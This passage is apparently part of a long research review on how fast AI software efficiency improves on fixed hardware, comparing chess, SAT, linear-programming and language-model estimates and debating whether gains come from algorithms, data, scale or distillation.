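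Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators could change their procedures. They reject both the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles and the wish to keep existing institutions as they are.

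Narayanan and Kapoor made the case at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and from people's adoption of those products. Each step has its own speed limits, and they expect the largest economic effects to take decades. An efficiency gain directly speeds up only invention, although it can also make products cheaper.

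Slow adoption might also slow the development of AI. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If so, even a lab with plenty of spare computing power would have to wait for people to use its products.

This doubt applies least inside AI companies. A lab can use a better training method in its next run without waiting for hospitals or regulators, and the acceleration METR measured happened in such a setting. In a note about Anthropic's data on automated research, Narayanan replies that people will remain a bottleneck there too. At many software companies, AI now writes almost all the code, yet they release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects AI to take over any task that someone can specify, leaving people with the work that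 connects the tasks. He accepts that this could change if AI improved itself in a closed loop without people, and he considers such a loop a good target for regulation.

### Where the two sides part

These doubts are independent of one another. Evidence that researchers could have made all the past gains on a fixed set of chips would answer Ho's doubt, but clinical trials would still take years. Two of the doubts even imply different patterns of progress. If methods have low ceilings, researchers will find most of the gains quickly and then run out, whereas Thorstad argues that gains remain but get harder to find.

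Nor do the doubters all expect small gains. Ho thinks software is improving very quickly, Byrnes expects a new method to produce superintelligence, and Kapoor and colleagues expect rapid progress in capability. Much of their disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about where gains come from and what follows from them. It comes down to six questions:

- How large have past efficiency gains been? Ho's 80% range runs from twofold to 50-fold a year.
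- Did they come from new algorithms, better data or larger training runs? Gains that came from larger runs would be hard to repeat on a fixed set of chips.
- How much ability does a trained model still have that un-hobbling could release?
- Can AI find efficiency gains itself, or does it mostly help people find them faster?
- Can research continue at speed without more hardware for experiments?
- How quickly and cheaply does a gain spread from the laboratory that found it to other developers and users?

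## How much software has gained on fixed hardware

People can measure the effect of better chess software directly by running old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Nobody can do this for language models at full size, because a fair test would mean repeating the largest training runs with old methods. Most estimates come from the records of models that developers have released. The central estimates of the software gain run from about 2.5-fold to 16-fold a year. After three years, a fixed set of chips could do the work of about 16 times as many chips at the lower rate, or about 4,000 times as many at the higher one.

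### Chess on old and new machines

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using 480 chips built for chess. Michael Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimates how small a computer would have been enough with better software. Hippke simulated slower processors by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, could examine in a game. He ran 10,000 games against slowed copies of Stockfish and a series of older programs to get an Elo rating for each speed. He then matched the speeds to real processors and the years they went on sale.

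Stockfish 8 played at Kasparov's level, about 2,850 Elo points, when limited to 68 million instructions per second. A 486 desktop processor from 1994 manages about 70 million, so an ordinary desktop computer running Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. At its widest, the gap between Stockfish and the best programs of the time was two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The gap was smaller on the slower machines of the 386 era, because they could examine so few positions that no program played well on them.

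Hippke repeated the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using measurements of how many positions per second Stockfish examines on various processors instead of general speed ratings. That moved the date of the first suitable desktop computer from 1994 to 1997. Real desktop programs reached Kasparov's level on the hardware of their day only around 2006, so the gap was still about ten years. The dates are rough because the speeds assigned to each year could be off by a factor of a few for the older machines. Hippke also ran Stockfish without adapting it to old processors, which probably made it look weaker than it could have been.

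The amount of hardware a software improvement could replace depended heavily on the machine's speed. When Stockfish could examine 17 million positions per move, halving that number lowered its rating by only 14 Elo points. At 8,500 positions per move, halving lowered it by 335 points. A 50-point software gain would therefore be equivalent to about six times as much hardware near the fast end of the range, but only about 10% more at the slow end.

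Paul Christiano asked for the reverse test, running an old program on new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke first tried Rebel 6, from a family of programs among the strongest in the 1990s. It lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, so he couldn't measure how much worse it was. He then compared Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13, which came out about eight years later. The old version needed 32 times as much compute to play equally well (uncertainty range 30 to 35).

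Over the same eight years, desktop processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. That is an improvement of about 1.3-fold a year, compared with about 1.5-fold for software. Giving the old version eight times as much compute closed 30% to 50% of the Elo gap, depending on the rating list, so Hippke credits software with the other 50% to 70%. He tested only games lasting 30 seconds or less but expects slower games to give a similar result.

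These experiments are the clearest evidence that ordinary hardware can have a large reserve of performance without anyone noticing. They are weaker evidence that people could have used that reserve sooner. A computer from 1997 could have run Stockfish 8, but it would have been a poor tool for developing it, because chess programmers test each change by playing thousands of fast games, which takes a lot of computing power.

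Chess programs based on neural networks, the kind of software behind language models, also ran less efficiently on old machines. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, one such program, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium. Some older machines might not have been able to run such a program at all.

### Logic problems and production plans

Computer scientists have made similar comparisons for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true. Engineers use them to check chip designs, among other things. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on 20-year-old computers. They found that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware.

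The most famous figure of this kind is a 43-million-fold speedup in linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when every cost and limit is a weighted sum. It comes from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, and a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers made it widely known. His example was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000, so the gain from algorithms alone was roughly a doubling every year.

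That was only one problem, but in 2022 Thorsten Koch and colleagues published a comparison that used many problems and programs from about 2001 and 2020. On average, hardware became about 20 times as fast over that period. Algorithms became about nine times as fast for linear programming, or 12% a year, and about 50 times as fast for the harder kind of problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. These averages understate the progress, because the old programs could not solve many of the problems in a reasonable time.

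The comparisons suggest that software often improves about as fast as hardware, but that the rate differs enormously between problems. They all measure the computation needed to run a finished program, not to train one, so they are a poor guide to how large the gains in training language models should be.

### The latest estimates for language models

The newest estimate for language models is also one of the lowest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the gain at about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. This is an average of four earlier results. Half the weight goes to a figure based on the falling price of using models, of which *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms. The rest is divided equally among these results:

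- 2.7-fold a year for the training of language models;
- 2.5-fold a year for image recognition;
- 1.09-fold a year for changes to language models that help equally at every scale of training.

The last figure is far below the others because it leaves out every gain that grew with the size of the training run. Without that figure, Tadepalli's average would be about threefold. His weights also reflect his interest in how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, so he cares most about how much compute it takes to run a model. The three training-based results cover roughly the decade from 2012, before reasoning models existed.

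A second result from 2026 is based on newer models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effect of training compute on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from the effects of release date, developer and the particular model. Matching the scores of late 2024 with the methods of early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute. The periods are a little over a year and a half apart, so the gain was about 3.4-fold a year. On a test of difficult mathematics, the gain over the whole period was 11-fold.

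Other publications from 2026 mostly repeat older figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gain at two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites published estimates of threefold to 60-fold.

Most estimates of training efficiency depend on each model's training compute, capability and release date. Developers often keep the compute secret, and capability tests soon become too easy. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, could distinguish between the best models for only about four years. Researchers have two main ways of estimating a yearly rate from these incomplete records.

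### Following the cheapest model

The simpler method is to track the least training compute needed to reach a given score. A researcher picks a score, lists the models that reach it in order of release, and keeps only those that took less training compute than every model before them. A line through the remaining models gives the rate at which the required compute fell.

Aaron Scher used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index that averages ten tests, for models released between 2023 and 2025. He could draw a trend line at 12 score levels. On the median line, the training compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels where he trusted the data more was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60 for the title. Taking other evidence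 into account, he guessed 20-fold, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate how fast such gains can be. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests with about a tenth of the training compute. That reduction in training compute is equivalent to about 40-fold a year. However, the newer model is more expensive to use, because it costs about as much per token and writes many more tokens as it reasons before answering.

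Scher's lines fall at rates ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and none has more than eight models on it. The fastest begins with xAI's Grok 3, the first model in his data to reach that line's capability level. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. Grok 3 had probably used far more compute than the best methods required, since nobody had made a huge discovery in that week.

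One critic argued that Scher's high numbers came mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, two models whose developers were thought to have made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of compute. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. The critic conceded that the objection was wrong, but still thought it a bad sign that removing two models could change the average so much.

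Both also agreed that threefold a year was too low for this kind of progress. Scher predicted that the compute needed to reach one score level would fall 20-fold in the next year, and the critic predicted 13-fold. They disagreed mostly about how much of that fall would come from real improvement in methods. The critic expected some of it to come from models trained to do well on the tests.

The method is unreliable when two models come out close together. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's GPT-5 was released about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would be about 240-million-fold a year. The median of many lines is much more robust than any single line, so Scher's 16-fold is a better summary of his data than the 60-fold in his title.

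### Fitting a statistical model

The other method is to fit a formula for how capability depends on compute and time to the data. It uses all the models in a collection, including those that never used the least compute to reach any level of capability. The disadvantage is that the answer depends on the formula we choose.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. It used data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to model how well each one predicted text, based on its size, amount of training text and date. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. The 95% range was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. With updated data, the range widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. The study covers only the main training run on text,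 so it leaves out gains from post-training.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies its straight-line formula, C = k · log F + b, in two steps. First, Ho, Denain and colleagues found the slope, k, by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Three generations of Llama models, with four models in each, gave an average of 0.168. Second, they found that the height of the line, b, had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly efficiency gain is then

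e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, because the less extra compute adds to capability, the more of the progress must come from better methods. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a gain of fourfold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the Llama 3.1 models were so different. A result meant to apply to the whole field therefore depends on twelve models from one company. As a check, the researchers also followed the cheapest models, as Scher did, and got about tenfold a year, with individual results from twofold to 400-fold.

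Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a more practical measure of capability, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They found that ten times as much training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long if the methods stay the same. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Compute alone would have had to grow about 14-fold a year to produce that. If compute grew about fourfold a year, software improvements must account for the remaining factor of 3.5.

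Their own estimate is also 3.5-fold, with a 95% range from about twofold to 37-fold. It has the advantage of including gains from post-training, because METR tests finished models. But the link between compute and time horizon comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and Llama 3.1 gave the unusual result in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

Comparing two models can serve as a rough check on both methods. Ho compares OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, with its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The two took about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, where GPT-3 scored 43.9%. Ho uses other GPT models to estimate how much compute the old training methods would have needed to match the newer model's score, and gets a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

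Over five years, that is a gain of between about 30-fold and 3,000-fold. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so matching gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3's methods would have taken between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. The upper figure is about twice the compute used to train Grok 4. Such a wide range is unsurprising because MMLU scores have been close to their maximum since GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and near the top of a test a small difference in score can correspond to a large difference in compute. Also, gpt-oss-20b can reason before it answers, whereas the models behind Ho's comparison line do not.

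People who follow the field closely tend to guess higher than the average published result. Eli Lifland, in *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, found most measurements were between 2.5-fold and 3.5-fold a year, but his own best guess was 6.3-fold. Dario Amodei, who can see Anthropic's internal results, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho's guess of tenfold includes post-training, which most published estimates do not fully cover.

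| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Average of four earlier results | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023, main training run only | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3×, later 1.5–64× |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025, gains shared by all developers | about 3.4× | not given |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | 3.5× | 2–37× |
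| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined score on many tests | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho's overall guess | Judgement, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) | 2–200× around a guess of 20× |

The estimates are not fully independent. Tadepalli's average includes the result from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, several of the others use Epoch AI's figures for training compute, and Ho worked on two of the studies. Still, different measures of capability all lead to gains of at least roughly twofold a year, and much slower gains would be hard to square with the record. It is much less certain whether the true figure is threefold or tenfold.

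### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Estimates vary partly because people use the same words for two kinds of progress. Scher calls one catch-up, which is the fall in the compute needed for something AI can already do. The other is frontier progress, which is the improvement in the best available model that comes from better methods rather than more compute. These correspond to what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect.

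Catch-up is easy to observe because after one model first reaches a capability, later models match it with less compute. To measure frontier progress, researchers have to guess, for example, how good a model the size of 2025's best would have been with 2020 methods. They can train a series of small models with the old methods and extend the trend, but it may not hold at a much larger scale.

Catch-up could well be faster. Once a capable model exists, developers can distil smaller ones from it. They also know the capability is possible, and they may learn how the first developer achieved it. But if extra compute brings diminishing improvement at the frontier, even a modest improvement in methods there could be equivalent to a very large increase in compute. Scher is unsure how strong this effect is on practical tasks.

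Mertens and colleagues found that, among the major developers, the compute needed for a fairly low score fell 50-fold in about two years. When they included small developers, it fell about 8,000-fold. At the frontier, they attribute 80% to 90% of performance to training compute, and this share rose over the period. They conclude that the best models improve because of scale rather than better methods.

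That conclusion depends on how much training compute grew in the data. The best model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared progress in methods contributed a factor of 7.5. These are 3.7 and 0.9 orders of magnitude, so compute would account for about 80% of the total even though methods were improving more than threefold a year. The growth in compute is also large partly because the best model in the data for the first period is Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which was more capable. Starting from GPT-4 would make the growth in compute much smaller.

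Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 2.7 times as much training compute adds about 6.5 points, so this rise is roughly equivalent to effective compute growing 8.6-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year, its average rate since 2020, software would account for only about a 1.7-fold gain. But if training compute grew as little as Ho observed for the year before February 2026, software would account for most of the growth in effective compute.

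For a hardware overhang, the distinction between catch-up and frontier progress affects what existing chips could do. If catch-up is fast, the chips people already own can soon train many systems as good as today's best and, if those systems are smaller, run more copies of them. Fast catch-up does not necessarily let the same chips produce something much better. A forecast such as Aschenbrenner's, in which software helps bring AI to the level of a human researcher, depends on the frontier rate. Scher's 16-fold figure is a catch-up rate, so it should not go into such a forecast unchanged.

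### Problems with the records

Every estimate based on released models treats software progress as what remains after subtracting the effect of compute. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. Any mistake about compute, capability or the shape of the formula therefore distorts the estimate of software progress. The most important mistake may be ignoring that some gains depend on scale, because a laboratory that did not enlarge its training runs could get less out of them.

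Laboratories also differ in skill, but Ho admits that one of his papers assumed they all had equally good methods at any given time. If models from more skilled laboratories tended to appear later in the data, the formula would count their skill as progress over time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that errors of this kind could make the estimates much too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as low as one ninth of the paper's estimate.

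Mertens and colleagues found differences large enough to make this a serious worry. They estimate that DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Even within one company, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as models near the bottom. Because their method allows for lasting differences between developers, this problem affects their estimate of a 3.4-fold gain a year less than it affects most of the other figures. The method could still miss differences in how fast developers improved.

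Test scores can rise faster than general ability. Developers know which tests people will use to judge a new model, and they can choose training data that suits those tests. Test questions also leak into training text over time. Scher's index is also biased because it includes recent tests of how well models use tools, which few developers were training for in 2023. This makes older models look worse than they did on the tasks of their own day. Ho thinks such problems should make people only slightly more sceptical of estimates of fast progress, because newer models also do better on tasks outside the tests.

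Missing data on post-training can distort the estimates in either direction. Most compute figures cover only the main training run. If a laboratory used as much compute for post-training as for that run, leaving it out would make the model look twice as efficient as it was. Scher believes that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as the main run for the vast majority of the models he studied, although Grok 4 was a clear exception. When a developer distils a smaller model from a larger one, the figures also leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

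The older studies have the opposite problem, because they measure how well a model predicts text straight after its main training run and so miss whatever post-training adds. Anthropic once put that gain at about threefold a year, but called the estimate informal and gave no reasoning. If it were right and multiplied the 2.7-fold yearly gain from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, the total would be about eightfold a year, close to Ho's guess of tenfold.

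## Whether the gains come from new algorithms, better data or larger scale

Ho's guess of a tenfold gain every year implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to explain by the differences in their designs alone. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and it has newer ways of relating tokens to one another and keeping track of their order. Otherwise the two are much alike. Larger scale, better data or a very small number of ideas may account for most of the gain.

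### Putting old parts back into a new model

The yearly estimate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compounds to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions behind that gain. They started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million weights, swapped in one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well.

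No single component made a large difference. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and doing it before each layer's main calculation instead of after cut the necessary compute by a factor of 1.87. A better rule for adjusting the weights cut it by a factor of 1.67, and a better way of encoding word order by 1.44. The gains also overlapped. When the researchers put back four old components at once, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although the separate results multiply to 3.55. They suspect that an old component does worse in a modern model than it did in the models of its own day, so testing one component at a time exaggerates its importance.

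The complete modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. According to published results, inventions that the researchers did not test add less than a factor of ten. Together, these gains come to less than 100-fold, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the Transformers, on the same collection of web text. At 10^15 FLOP the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, but at 3 × 10^16 FLOP it was 26 times as efficient. For each design, they fitted a curve of this form:

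L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

L is the model's error in predicting text, 1.9 is the error the researchers assume no model could remove, C is the training compute, and A is a constant. The exponent α, which determines how quickly the error falls as compute grows, is 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. When the two errors are set equal, the Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM grows roughly as C^0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in compute. A Transformer with the four old components has an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the improvements since 2017 gave a small gain of nearly the same size at every scale.

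The other large gain comes from the Chinchilla correction. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. With ten times as much compute, developers would make the model about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla paper found that model size and training text should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues analysed this correction mathematically, and their formula gives a gain of only about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP but about sevenfold at 10^23. A single figure for the gain, such as Aschenbrenner's threefold, can therefore be right for only one size of training run.

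In the version of the paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, all the inventions together account for a 6,930-fold gain by 2023. The move to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction are responsible for about 2,700-fold, and everything else adds a factor of only about 2.6. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two changes make up close to 90% of the gain. In the November 2026 revision of the preprint, which first appeared in 2025, the inventions together account for a 3,360-fold gain, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained instead of 3.2.

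### Two lines with different slopes

A graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute shows how larger training runs can be mistaken for new algorithms. The horizontal distance between the Transformer's line and the LSTM's is the efficiency gain. It widens toward the right because the Transformer's line starts higher and is steeper. Suppose a laboratory switches from LSTMs to Transformers and then keeps its methods fixed, but makes its training runs 4.2 times as large every year, the historical rate for leading models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency would still rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, although it would not rise at all relative to the laboratory's first Transformer.

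Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers what the same inventions would have achieved if compute had not grown. Before the latest revision, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and almost all of the improvement would still have come from the switch to Transformers.

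It is less clear that earlier estimates mistook gains from scale for gains from new algorithms. A commenter on Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had data on models of many sizes from different years, so a statistical analysis should have found no progress if later models had done no better than earlier ones with the same compute. But the commenter adds that compute increased so closely with release date in the data that the results are very noisy.

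The scale explanation is weakest in how far it extrapolates. The largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and those on LSTMs used less than 10^17, but the totals apply to runs of about 10^23. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" over five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in the slopes causes a large error in the total. In the revised paper, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% puts the total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP.

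It is also unknown how well a carefully tuned large LSTM would do. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly tried with LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, so a company could afford to repeat them at a much larger scale.

Another uncertainty is whether the gain from mixture-of-experts grows with compute, which would make scale more important. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies that found it grows with compute. One puts it at sevenfold for 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20-fold for 10^20 FLOP. A commenter under *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, suggests that the twofold figure is low because a mixture-of-experts model needs several times as many tokens per active weight as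 an ordinary Transformer, so a comparison that gives both the same ratio understates its advantage.

The experiments show convincingly that Transformers gain more from extra compute than LSTMs do, but they provide little evidence about the exact size of the gain at 10^23 FLOP. Scale cannot explain the progress that Ho noted in a year when training compute grew little.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so they could not have found a gain from better data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. His main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. The two have almost the same design and training method, but Qwen3 performs so much better that matching it with an unlimited supply of Llama 2's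 data would take many orders of magnitude more compute.

Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, which only occasionally contained mathematics or code. Qwen3's developers trained it on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to teach the skills that people test. Millidge expects that Llama 2 would still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but nobody measures that. He attributes part of the efficiency gain to no longer spending compute on things that users do not need. If he is right, that part of the gain does not improve every ability equally.

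Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI laboratories. The laboratories pay doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and they buy detailed copies of websites such as Amazon in which models can practise tasks. Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence for his overall claim. He proposes a test in which researchers would train old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

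*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), an article on Dwarkesh Patel's website, has since reported such an experiment. The researchers chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on the combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Switching from the oldest data to the newest made training 12 times as efficient, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest made it only 3.7 times as efficient.

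The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. In terms of compute, however, the gains overlap. Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the 44-fold or so that would result from multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold.

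The result supports Millidge, but only for small models. Removing poor text helps a small model greatly because it has little capacity. A large model can learn from far more text, and strict filtering may leave so little that the model must be trained on it dozens of times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering became less useful as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. The experiment behind the first result also left out synthetic data and the work of paid experts, which are central to Millidge's argument. The choice of tests affects the answer too. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the web pages from 2019, probably because the tests covered little of that material.

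Records of released models rarely separate the effect of data from that of skill so clearly. A commenter under Byrnes's post noted that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with roughly a tenth of the compute. No technique in the Gopher paper obviously explained this, and the commenter took it as evidence of a large gain without distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes replied that DeepMind's training collection contained 2.1 terabytes of books, while the collection used for the other two families contained about 0.1 terabytes. He accepted that better settings or unpublished methods could also explain the difference.

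Byrnes argues that better training data only slightly improves how well models predict a fixed collection of text, which is what the 22,000-fold gain concerns. Better data can help much more with test questions. Ho's guess of tenfold a year is about capability in general, so data could explain much of the million-fold puzzle but little of the 22,000-fold gain.

### What distillation can and cannot do

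Distillation is the clearest case of data reducing the need for compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which researchers trained on the outputs of a larger model, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer weights, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, a nominal efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold.

But the developers needed BERT first. Training both models took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone, and the resulting model was slightly less capable. Distillation saves compute for anyone who wants to reproduce an existing ability or make many copies of it. It does not by itself advance the frontier, because the larger model must have the ability before it can supply the examples. Ho thinks distillation is probably less important at the frontier, although he sees some chance that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 learned partly from the company's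 larger GPT-4.5.

Under Byrnes's post, a commenter argued that distillation could give only a single jump in efficiency, after which small models would improve only as fast as the large ones they learned from. Byrnes answered with an example in which one developer distils Anthropic's Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion weights, and another distils the later Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. The better teacher could make up for the smaller size, so the two small models might get the same scores. The cost of running a model at that level would then keep falling as long as the large models kept improving, even if distillation itself did not improve. The commenter largely accepted this. Byrnes thinks this effect is the main reason for the threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to run models of a given quality.

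This kind of fast progress depends on someone continuing to pay for larger models. Ho is not sure that distillation explains enough of the measured gains, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast gains.

### A few large ideas and many small ones

Byrnes agrees with much of both explanations. In February 2026, in the revised version of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he sorted the advances in language models into five groups:

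- changes to the core learning method;
- techniques that make long inputs practical;
- code improvements for particular chips and training setups;
- better data, including distillation;
- changes such as training on human ratings, reasoning and the ability to handle images, which he does not think fit a measure of efficiency.

He thinks the core learning method's efficiency has grown by less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. He estimates a factor of two or three from mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 from the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another factor of two from techniques they did not test.

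The last factor is a guess, and Byrnes increased his total after others objected. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. One of them, Muon, a new rule for adjusting weights, was worth about a factor of two by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that their study ended in the first half of 2023 and that these later techniques were probably important. Another commenter objected to the fifth group, arguing that if reasoning training lets a small model match a larger one, the saving in compute is an efficiency gain like any other. That commenter also doubted that anyone can separate data from algorithms here, since practice problems with checkable answers were of little use until someone invented a way to train on them.

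### Amodei's fourfold estimate

Byrnes's breakdown is hard to reconcile with Dario Amodei's guess in 2025 that software efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Amodei wrote that leading companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. Byrnes calculates that fourfold annual gains would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which he finds unbelievable for work that had used Transformers throughout. He suspects that Amodei counted some gains twice.

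One of his examples is a company that gets 60% of the rated speed from its chips during training. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%, which they might fairly call a 1.5-fold software gain. If the company had doubled its chips, it would now be doing twice as much computation as before, but multiplying the two improvements would wrongly give three times as much. Similarly, engineers may adapt their methods to a new chip that calculates faster with less precise numbers, and credit software with an improvement that an outsider would already count under hardware.

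Figures from another commenter fit this suspicion. Nvidia reached about 30% of a chip's rated speed in a 2019 training system, Google 46% with its PaLM model in 2022, and Meta about 40% with Llama 3.1 in 2024. Engineers did a lot of work over those years, but mostly to keep ever larger clusters from slowing down.

Others replied that Amodei had given fourfold a year only as the rate at the time. He also mentioned his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year. If the rate rose smoothly from that to fourfold in 2025, the gain over those five years was about 120-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold at a constant fourfold rate. Byrnes changed his wording but still thinks Amodei's account implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, since three of the occasional tenfold improvements alone would give 1,000-fold.

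That depends heavily on how often "every once in a while" is. Amodei may also have meant the figure to include better data, as one commenter had assumed, which would make it much easier to believe. Byrnes has no experience of training language models and admits that it feels strange to correct Amodei about it. His examples show how double counting could happen, but outsiders can't tell whether it did without Anthropic's records.

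### Repeating GPT-2 for $73

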